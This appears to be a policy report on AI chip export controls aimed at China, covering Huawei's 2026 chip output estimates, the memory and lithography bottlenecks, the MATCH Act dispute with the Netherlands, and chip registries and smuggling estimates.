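For Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100s. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

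| Chip and source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950 models count as about half an H100 each. The older 910C counts for more, about 0.8, because it contains more silicon.

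Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, though Epoch AI's widest range extends to 6%. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, which would put China's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's total depends most on which memory is counted. The 950PR is suited mainly to the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt, because later stages need faster memory. Leaving out the 950PR cuts Huawei's total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM cuts it to 120,000, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's. The estimate for smuggled memory is especially uncertain because Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

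Timing matters almost as much for the Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026. Epoch AI treats this as the year-end rate, not the average, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These adjustments reduce the estimated number of Huawei chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

SMIC's disputed yield, by contrast, hardly affects the 2026 figure. Suppose SMIC allocates 20,000 wafers a month to Huawei's AI chips, well under half of the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected it would have for advanced chips by the end of 2025. With 143 dies of 400 mm² per wafer and a yield of 20%, the lowest of the rumoured figures, those wafers would be enough for 3.4 million chips a year. The yield would have to fall below 9% before wafers, rather than memory, limited Huawei to 1.5 million chips.

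By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers a month could realistically provide millions of Ascend dies per year, rather than the millions per month stated in SemiAnalysis' article. Each 910C die measures 665 mm², so only 80 fit on a wafer, and even perfect production would give 1.6 million a month.

It is easy to confuse dies with chips. Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), and the American Enterprise Institute uses the same target. Each chip has two dies, so the plan was for about 800,000 chips and doesn't support Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, which does match Epoch AI's figure. If the older plan proved right, Huawei's computing power would be about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

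The American Enterprise Institute and IAPS both estimate China's output at 1–2% of American or US-led output. This is plausible as a share of computing power, but only if one leaves out the 950PR or accepts the lower production plan. It can't be a share of the number of chips, because Huawei makes too many.

### How fast output is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July, when the data end.

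At that pace, a year-old output figure is too low by more than half. Recent sales also make up most of the world's stock. If total capacity grows 2.5 times in a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. A government that started recording every new chip today would miss the existing stock, but after a year of similar growth its register would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

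## Choosing the stage at which to apply a rule

Much of the world's AI computing power is new, so a government can do a lot to limit another country's share by controlling new supply. The table compares eight stages at which it could do that. The ratings are rough judgements and assume the aim is to deny computing power to a rival. Reversibility is how fully the earlier trade would return if the government dropped the rule.

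| Stage | Time to effect | Firms to police | Ease of counting | Harm to ordinary trade | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Years | Five main toolmakers | High for lithography | Low for EUV, high for older machines | Medium |
| Machine parts | Months for spares, years for new machines | Thousands | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Servicing of installed machines | Disputed, probably a year or more | ASML, Tokyo Electron and their contractors | Low | High | Low |
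| HBM | Months, once stockpiles run out | Three | Medium | Low | High until local makers catch up |
| Foundry services | Months, once stockpiles run out | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | High | Low if limited to AI chips | High until local fabs catch up |
| Finished chips | Months for new supply | A few designers, many resellers | High at the factory, low after resale | Medium | Sales can restart, but sellers can't recall chips |
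| Remote access | Days | Many cloud companies | Low | Medium | High |
| Electricity | Days at home, no effect abroad | Local utilities | High for large sites | High | High |

HBM looks like the best single stage at which to deny access. It has few sellers and little use outside AI, so a ban does little harm to makers of phones or cars. Its main weakness is that a stack is about the size of a fingernail and easy to smuggle.

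The parts inside chipmaking machines are much harder to control. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of these subsystems, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept parts from several vendors. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that Japanese suppliers could therefore replace some of the parts that the United States stopped selling to Chinese toolmakers. McGuire worked on these controls at the White House and wants them tightened.

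The ranking changes for other aims. A government that wants a register of AI chips would start at the foundry, while one enforcing an agreed limit on training would care more about remote access.

### How long a ban takes to work

A ban on finished chips cuts new supply within months, but chips already in the country keep working. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI computing power when a ban starts and gets no more. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold each year, the country's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Smuggling and domestic production would slow this decline.

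A ban on new machines takes longer to have an effect because existing fabs keep producing chips, and may produce more as their yields improve. Buyers can also stockpile machines before a ban begins. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban today might not slow them much before late 2029.

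A newcomer is more vulnerable. In 2018 the United States restricted sales of American machines to Fujian Jinhua, a young Chinese memory-chip maker, and McGuire says the company nearly went out of business.

Making AI chips takes few immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one machine could expose wafers at most 2.4 million times a year. If each wafer needs 100 immersion exposures, which is probably too many for a 7 nm chip, nine machines running without a break could process 18,000 wafers a month. At half that speed, it would take 18 machines to process the same number. This output is close to the 20,000 wafers a month that could supply Huawei with over 3 million AI chips a year, even at a 20% yield.

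China bought about 90 immersion lithography machines in 2024. Lithography seems to limit Huawei less than memory does, judging by figures from the American Enterprise Institute, although the institute calls logic chip production China's most consequential bottleneck. New immersion machines would matter more if China overcame its high-bandwidth memory constraint or moved to finer nodes that need many more exposures.

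### What the US controls show, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Because the block came before any delivery, the control was unusually simple. China had no EUV machines to keep using after the ban, so there was no dispute over servicing them.

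EUV machines are also easy to count. ASML has made 340 and says it knows where every one is, including 26 that are out of use, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one had reached China. ASML called this impossible, and Lutnick has published no evidence.

McGuire says that Chinese makers of logic chips were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. Later controls also contributed to that gap, so the EUV ban can't account for all of it. The ban's effect was gradual. It didn't stop SMIC from selling 7 nm chips in 2022, but it held Chinese firms back more as the rest of the industry moved to nodes that depend on EUV.

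In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines used only to make advanced chips. It also barred American companies from supplying any machines to China's advanced fabs. The Netherlands and Japan imposed their own restrictions later. The Dutch limits on immersion machines took full effect on 1 January 2024, and Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy before then, according to Fortune's *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames transition year as high-end chip demand slumps* (2024). Governments should therefore agree on the date with allies before announcing a rule, because buyers can start stocking up after the first announcement.

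The chip half of the 2022 rule had a different flaw. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100 is up to 6.69 times faster than the H20. That gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400, one of the new cut-offs. But Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, which made it good at inference, and it outperformed nearly all the AI chips Chinese companies could make in volume. A limit on one feature lets a designer reduce that feature and keep the others, so regulators need to test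 a proposed threshold against the best chip someone could design just below it.

BIS restricted sales to China of HBM stacks sold separately in December 2024, 26 months after its first chip controls. By then Huawei had stockpiled HBM. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the HBM-equipped chips Huawei makes in 2026 use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The control still had a large effect, since half of Huawei's chips this year have slower memory instead of HBM. The effect would probably have been larger if BIS had imposed the control in 2022, before Huawei needed so much HBM.

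Stockpiles can also weaken controls on foundry services. The American Enterprise Institute says most of the 800,000 AI chips Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 came from wafers that TSMC made and Huawei imported before sanctions took effect.

### The gap for immersion machines

The Dutch limits cover ASML's three most advanced immersion models throughout China. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needs a licence only if it is going to certain advanced fabs, even though it too can make 7 nm chips. Other Chinese companies can buy it without a licence for older nodes.

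The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers, which have 80–85% of the world market. It found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of all immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. McGuire puts China's purchases at 15–20 machines a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024.

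These figures are for sales and don't show how the machines are used. Many of the machines may be making 28 nm chips, as their buyers said they would. But 18 machines might be enough to make Huawei's AI chips, so diverting even a small number would matter.

Rules that apply company by company make diversion easier. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A Chinese group can open a fab under a new name and buy machines for it until officials find out who is behind it. According to McGuire, some of Huawei's unlisted fabs are across the street from listed ones.

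The committee's figures for Lam Research suggest how quickly sales can move:

| Share of Lam's revenue from China | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already under US restrictions | 29% | 7% |
| Companies that the US restricted later, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |

The committee suggests that the newer customers were taking over the restricted customers' work, but it doesn't accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

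A supplier can still sell to a listed company if BIS grants it a licence. Between 2021 and 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely for older nodes.

Under a countrywide rule, officials need to know only that a machine is going to China, not who owns the fab. The committee wants such a rule for every machine that handles 300 mm wafers. Chipmakers use these machines for most chips at 90 nm and below, so the rule would also affect much ordinary production. The committee intends this because it wants to slow China's growth in older chips too. A government concerned only with AI could close most of the gap by restricting all immersion machines countrywide, with less disruption to trade.

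### Would fabs fail without servicing?

Stopping sales wouldn't affect the immersion machines already in China, so some American analysts want ASML to stop maintaining them. IO+ writes that without this maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12–18 months, but it gives no source.

The nearest earlier claim is in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, which says a cut-off would "significantly degrade" the machines in just a year. As support, it cites one unnamed expert's remark that the machines need maintenance by ASML about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute took its six-month figure from CNAS, so it isn't independent support. Two missed services would probably do some harm, but a service interval doesn't show how fast a machine deteriorates.

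In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that SMIC's best lithography machines might stop working by 2025. The forecast was not tested, because the Dutch government was still allowing ASML to service machines in China in April 2026, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026).

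The departure of American toolmakers in October 2022 is the closest thing to a test. As they left, the flash-memory maker YMTC tried to buy all the spare parts it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. YMTC survived, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* now reports that it is planning an unprecedented expansion.

SMIC had more trouble. In early 2025, problems with maintenance and newly installed machines reduced its yield for more than a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* notes that SMIC's engineers were servicing American machines without formal qualifications. SMIC lost revenue but kept producing. However, both companies could still get help from ASML with lithography, the area where China has the fewest alternatives.

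ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML mostly hires Chinese engineers for this work, and they would still be in China after the company left. Replacing parts would be harder. The lasers in immersion machines wear out, and the established suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply a substitute. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows what effect a cut-off would have.

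The number of machines also gives China some protection. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* counts about 343 ASML immersion machines there and expects trained staff and stocks of spare parts to prevent a sudden halt. Fabs could also take parts from some machines to keep others running. If Huawei's AI chips need only about 18 machines, the government could give those machines priority for years while ordinary chip production shrank. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would push up memory prices for everyone during a shortage.

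Hardwareluxx adds that Chinese companies might learn to build better machines by taking over the maintenance. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, doubt that companies can learn that much from physical access, because it can't give them the experience needed to make all the parts work together. Their argument is about EUV machines and may apply less to immersion machines, which are simpler.

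A servicing ban would probably reduce China's total chip output within a year or two, though the estimate of 12–18 months is a guess. Output of AI chips might be the last to fall.

### Selling chips while denying machines

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government to receive a 25% fee. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence, with case-by-case review.

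In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing data, which Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* summarises. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, all H200s or AMD's comparable MI325X. Sellers had applied to ship 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as alleged military-backed companies.

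If each chip counts as one H100, the approved chips have about as much computing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But few seem to have arrived. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce official said very few had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them to China.

Licence data are therefore a poor measure of supply. When Congress released similar figures for Huawei and SMIC in 2021, the Commerce Department said companies used only about half of their licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The H200 case also shows that lifting a chip ban may not restore the trade.

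Supporters of chip sales want Chinese AI companies to stay dependent on American hardware. Their best evidence is that many Chinese developers prefer CUDA and that Nvidia kept over half of China's market in 2025. If those customers moved to Huawei, their purchases would fund its next chips and they would write software for them. On this view, the US should sell chips but deny chipmaking machines, because machine controls limit what Huawei can make and chip sales deprive it of customers who would help it improve. The House Select Committee, whose chairman opposed sales of the H20, similarly argues that Chinese makers of these machines can't succeed without enough customers and feedback from engineers.

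Opponents argue that computing power is itself the American advantage. A memory shortage limits Huawei's sales, rather than a lack of customers, so an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest large unmet demand, even if some overlap. The gap in computing power that sales would narrow is also growing. McGuire calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best AI chip will have 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027.

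The opponents of selling have the better case as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Dependence also gives the seller influence only over future purchases, because delivered chips keep working. If Huawei solved its memory problem and began competing for customers, the case for selling would be much stronger.

John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, has proposed a compromise that would allow exports of chips only slightly better than those China can make in volume, and raise the limit as China improves. That would avoid giving up a large lead while still giving Huawei some competition. But to set the limit, officials would have to know what China can make. For 2025, the US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in China, while another analysis put Huawei's total output at 800,000, including chips made from stockpiled foreign parts.

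## Getting allied governments to apply the same rule

A countrywide ban on immersion machines would close most of the gap in the lithography controls, but the United States can't impose one simply by refusing its own exporters a licence. ASML is Dutch and Nikon is Japanese. Six governments have direct authority over the main stages of the chain:

| Government | Stages under its own law |
|---|---|
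| United States | Chip design (Nvidia, AMD), design software (Synopsys, Cadence), etching and deposition machines (Applied Materials, Lam Research), inspection machines (KLA), some HBM (Micron) |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines (ASML) |
| Japan | Immersion DUV machines (Nikon), etching, deposition and photoresist-coating machines (Tokyo Electron), machines that write photomasks, photoresist, wafers |
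| South Korea | Most HBM (SK hynix, Samsung), Samsung's foundry |
| Taiwan | Most advanced foundry work and packaging (TSMC) |
| Germany | EUV optics (Zeiss), lasers for EUV light sources (Trumpf), some wafers |

Export controls that the United States imposes alone can also backfire, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of the product lines that American toolmakers dominate, because developing a rival machine would cost billions and win little business. If the Americans withdrew from China, the first foreign company to build a substitute would have a large market to itself and could later use the product to compete with them elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

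### How a US rule reaches a Dutch machine

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory. The United States also claims authority over some goods that never enter it. Suppose ASML has assembled an NXT:1980i, its older immersion model, in the Netherlands for a fab in Shanghai, and the machine's laser comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. To decide whether US law applies, a lawyer would check five things:

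1. **American parts.** For most goods going to China, US law applies if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value. If the laser and other American parts come to 15%, this machine escapes. But BIS can lower the threshold to zero for a particular product, and then one controlled part is enough.
2. **American technology.** The foreign direct product rule itself doesn't depend on the value of the parts. It covers goods that a foreign company makes directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. A newer version for chipmaking machines also looks at the chips inside them. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, so nearly every modern lithography machine contains a chip that counts.
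3. **Destination.** The rule applies only to particular countries, buyers or uses, such as a fab that makes advanced chips.
4. **Exemptions.** BIS exempts chipmaking machines from certain allies, including the Netherlands and Japan. At present the Shanghai sale would probably pass at this step.
5. **Licence.** Without the exemption, ASML would need permission from BIS even if it already had a Dutch licence. If it shipped the machine anyway, ChinaTalk notes, the United States could fine it, seize assets or cut it off from American technology.

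The threat in the last step is what makes the rule effective, since ASML can't quickly replace Cymer.

*Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from the Dutch regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, points out that the American rule would leave Dutch law in place but add a second prohibition that a Dutch permit can't remove. The dispute is over whether the United States has the right to do that. States generally accept one another's authority over their own territory and citizens, but a Dutch company shipping a Dutch machine to China is neither American nor on American soil. The United States bases its claim on where the technology came from. European governments rejected the same claim in 1982, when President Reagan extended US controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. He withdrew the measure within five months.

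The claim is weaker for servicing, because a Dutch engineer who recalibrates a machine in Shanghai might not be exporting anything. American legislators have proposed using General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars people from servicing controlled goods when they know that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the export rules. The rule applies easily to a smuggled machine but is hard to apply to one that ASML sold lawfully years ago.

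### From the blocked EUV sale to the 2023 arrangement

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a secondhand account in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019 and have not allowed an EUV sale to China since.

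Washington imposed the October 2022 controls before its allies had agreed to anything. According to CSIS, it acted first because Chinese companies were buying chipmaking machines as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would bear the costs it was asking others to bear. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding", and the three governments published no text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the two allies had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from taking over the sales that American toolmakers had to give up.

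Taiwan had already said it would support enforcement of the direct product rule. South Korea had a different problem, because Samsung and SK hynix own large memory fabs in China. BIS gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their Chinese plants.

American pressure continued after the deal. In 2023 BIS made a disputed claim of authority over two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they contained any American content and were going to advanced Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch introduced their own licence requirement for both models and took over the licensing from the United States.

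Allied governments never matched the American rule that bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining machines in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines there, including models their governments would now refuse to let them sell. It is uncertain how much an allied ban on servicing would slow those fabs.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. One of its two main parts would ban sending the machines that China can't make well, above all immersion DUV, to any buyer in China. As introduced, the bill covered every immersion machine whatever its alignment accuracy, which would end the special treatment of the NXT:1980i. It exempted existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

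The other part cuts off particular Chinese companies much more broadly. The original bill covered SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and China's toolmakers, along with their affiliates and joint ventures. All these companies' fabs would lose parts and servicing as well as new machines.

American officials would first ask the allies to adopt equivalent rules. If any supplier country had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to its exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, as BillTrack50 records, but in an amended form. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the replacement text that the sponsor offered that day, was gentler on allies in several ways:

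| | As introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

Huawei and Hua Hong would still face the restrictions at any fab in China where they make advanced chips. The Senate version keeps the 150 days and the policy of denying servicing licences, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

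Either deadline would give Chinese buyers plenty of time to stockpile. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the 240-day deadline in late August. By then, buyers would have had more than a year's warning, counting from April 2026. Both House texts expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost impossible to change once they are in statute.

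As of 6 December 2026, the act is not law. Its sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed from lawmakers, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Eastland reports minimal changes apart from one concession, which would let toolmakers apply for American permission to service restricted machines. Earlier provisions would have banned that work outright.

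That concession may be smaller than it sounds. The replacement text from April also dropped the policy of denial for servicing, but another clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard" as exports. That standard is a presumption of denial, so unless the final bill removes the clause, a toolmaker that applies for a servicing licence could still expect a refusal.

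### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" in November. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The servicing concession didn't change his mind. Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, adds that if the bill passed, the government would look for ways to counter its application.

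The prime minister, Rob Jetten, has written to Congress and plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. He objects on principle to Washington intervening in foreign companies and thinks existing rules make the bill unnecessary. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supports Jetten. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that "there is no leakage" from European controls. The second claim is hard to reconcile with IAPS's report that Huawei obtained immersion machines through affiliated companies.

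ASML has a lot of money at stake in China, which supplied 29.1% of its sales in 2025 and should supply about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated a loss of 14–15% of revenue (€4.6–4.9 billion a year on 2025 revenue) and 16–17% of operating income. The estimate makes more sense if it includes lost machine sales, although IO+ attributes it to a servicing ban alone. Estimates usually put ASML's service revenue in China at only $1–1.5 billion, or roughly 3–4% of its 2025 sales.

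Dassen and the Dutch government also argue that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's work on its own machines. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. He is probably right about China's intention, but ASML can still gain from a delay because the money it earns in the meantime helps pay for research.

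### The case for equal treatment

The uneven rule on servicing is the sponsors' best evidence because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China provides up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) summarises the House Select Committee's finding that ASML and Tokyo Electron sharply increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as the American rules tightened.

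The committee also reports that the five largest toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Three of the five are American, so the total doesn't show that allied toolmakers took business from American ones.

Not all American toolmakers want equality on these terms, and toolmakers would presumably prefer to be equally free to sell. The act would also stop American companies from selling some machines that they can still sell in China. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* notes that Applied Materials depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does. In October, SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, and two other business groups asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments, warning that technical definitions written into law go out of date.

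The Dutch can also argue that the treatment is unequal, because Washington was asking ASML to give up sales of older machines while it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. That argument will be weaker if Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package and would block sales of the next generation of chips after the H200 for at least 18 months.

### Persuasion, payment and pressure

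The longest-lasting control came from a shared view of the threat. The Dutch have kept EUV machines out of China for seven years, though no treaty or American statute requires it. This was easier than meeting the demands of the MATCH Act would be, because ASML had no EUV business in China to lose. The United States has had less success persuading allies to stop servicing machines in China, which would take away existing income.

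Compensation could narrow that difference. The replacement text requires officials to report on what incentives allies would need, but it doesn't fund those incentives. If ASML lost €4.6–4.9 billion of revenue at its 2025 gross margin of 52.8%, it would lose about €2.5 billion of gross profit a year. Governments could afford to replace that with subsidies or guaranteed orders. Compensation wouldn't answer the objection about sovereignty, but it would make it easier for a Dutch minister to defend adopting the rule.

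Coercion would probably work on ASML, which can't risk losing its American parts. It is less likely to win over the Dutch government, whose customs officers and licensing records help show where machines go. The Netherlands also has leverage, because American chipmakers can't make their best chips without ASML. When reporters asked Jetten whether he would use that leverage, he said the country had to be prepared for everything, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

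Pressure has worked best when the ally ended up writing its own rule, as with the two immersion models in 2024. The MATCH Act would allow for this by letting officials lift the American control once a country matched it, though they would have to restore it within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own. But the replacement text requires allied controls to have "the same practical effect" as the American ones, which leaves little room for a partial deal.

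Amuse on X imagines a deal that Jetten might offer in Miami. The Dutch would stop servicing the best machines at several advanced fabs, share intelligence on buyers and let Washington check compliance. In return, licensing for older fabs would remain case by case. For a government concerned mainly with AI chips, this could be more useful than a broader ban that the Dutch resist, but only if inspectors could confirm that machines and spare parts from the older fabs weren't ending up in the advanced ones.

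## Following chips after they are sold

AI chips are even harder to track than a few hundred lithography machines, because Nvidia alone makes millions of them a year and its customers can resell them. A government that restricts chip sales therefore also needs a way to find out where the chips end up.

### The records a chip leaves

After packaging, a chip goes to a server maker, which may sell the finished server through a distributor. The server ends up in a data centre, whose owner may rent it to tenants. Each of these companies keeps records for its own purposes.

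| Holder | Main records | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and test plants | Each chip's identity, test results, next destination | The eventual user |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | Later resale |
| Distributor | Invoices, customs forms, the buyer's statement of end use | Whether the statement is true |
| Data centre | Equipment lists, power use, repair requests | What tenants do with the chips |
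| Tenant | Contract, payments, hours of chip use | Whom the tenant is working for |

A chip can cross several borders for legitimate reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026) notes that chips can go through several rounds of testing, sometimes with more than one trip, before they reach a customer. Resale is a bigger problem because the server maker knows its first buyer but may never hear about the second.

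Records are better where a cloud company rents out the chips. Ansari points out that cloud companies already log chip types, hours of use, networking and power draw, partly for billing. A company that uses its own chips in its own building has no such reason to keep a log.

### What a registry would add

A chip registry would combine these records. Each entry would list a chip's serial number, model, TPP, location, owner and the owner's ultimate parent. Both parties to a sale would report the transfer, and owners would report chips they scrapped.

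With serial numbers, inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and 5% are missing. An inspector who asks for 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. The inspector has to read each identity from the chip itself.

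Nvidia could probably set up a registry fastest, but it would be policing its own customers. BIS could make reporting a condition of buying American chips, though foreign owners might not want a US agency to know where their data centres are. A host government can send inspectors to the site. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

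The United States has started to collect a small part of this information. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies that send AI chips without a licence to US-headquartered buyers in five countries must report every month. The National Law Review's list of required details includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, but not serial numbers. BIS can therefore add up the chips a company received but can't use the reports to check whether a particular chip is still there.

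CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes tighter control of chip deliveries through certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills. These measures would make false paperwork harder to use, but they wouldn't reveal a resale a year after delivery.

### How many chips have gone astray

Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, or about 10% at the median.

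Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and measures computing power instead of the number of chips. Indictments and investigative reporting provided evidence of diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling and for hardware that may never have reached China. Its median estimate of the smuggled computing power in China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts China's computing power from legal imports and domestic production at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled share could range from about 19% to 57%.

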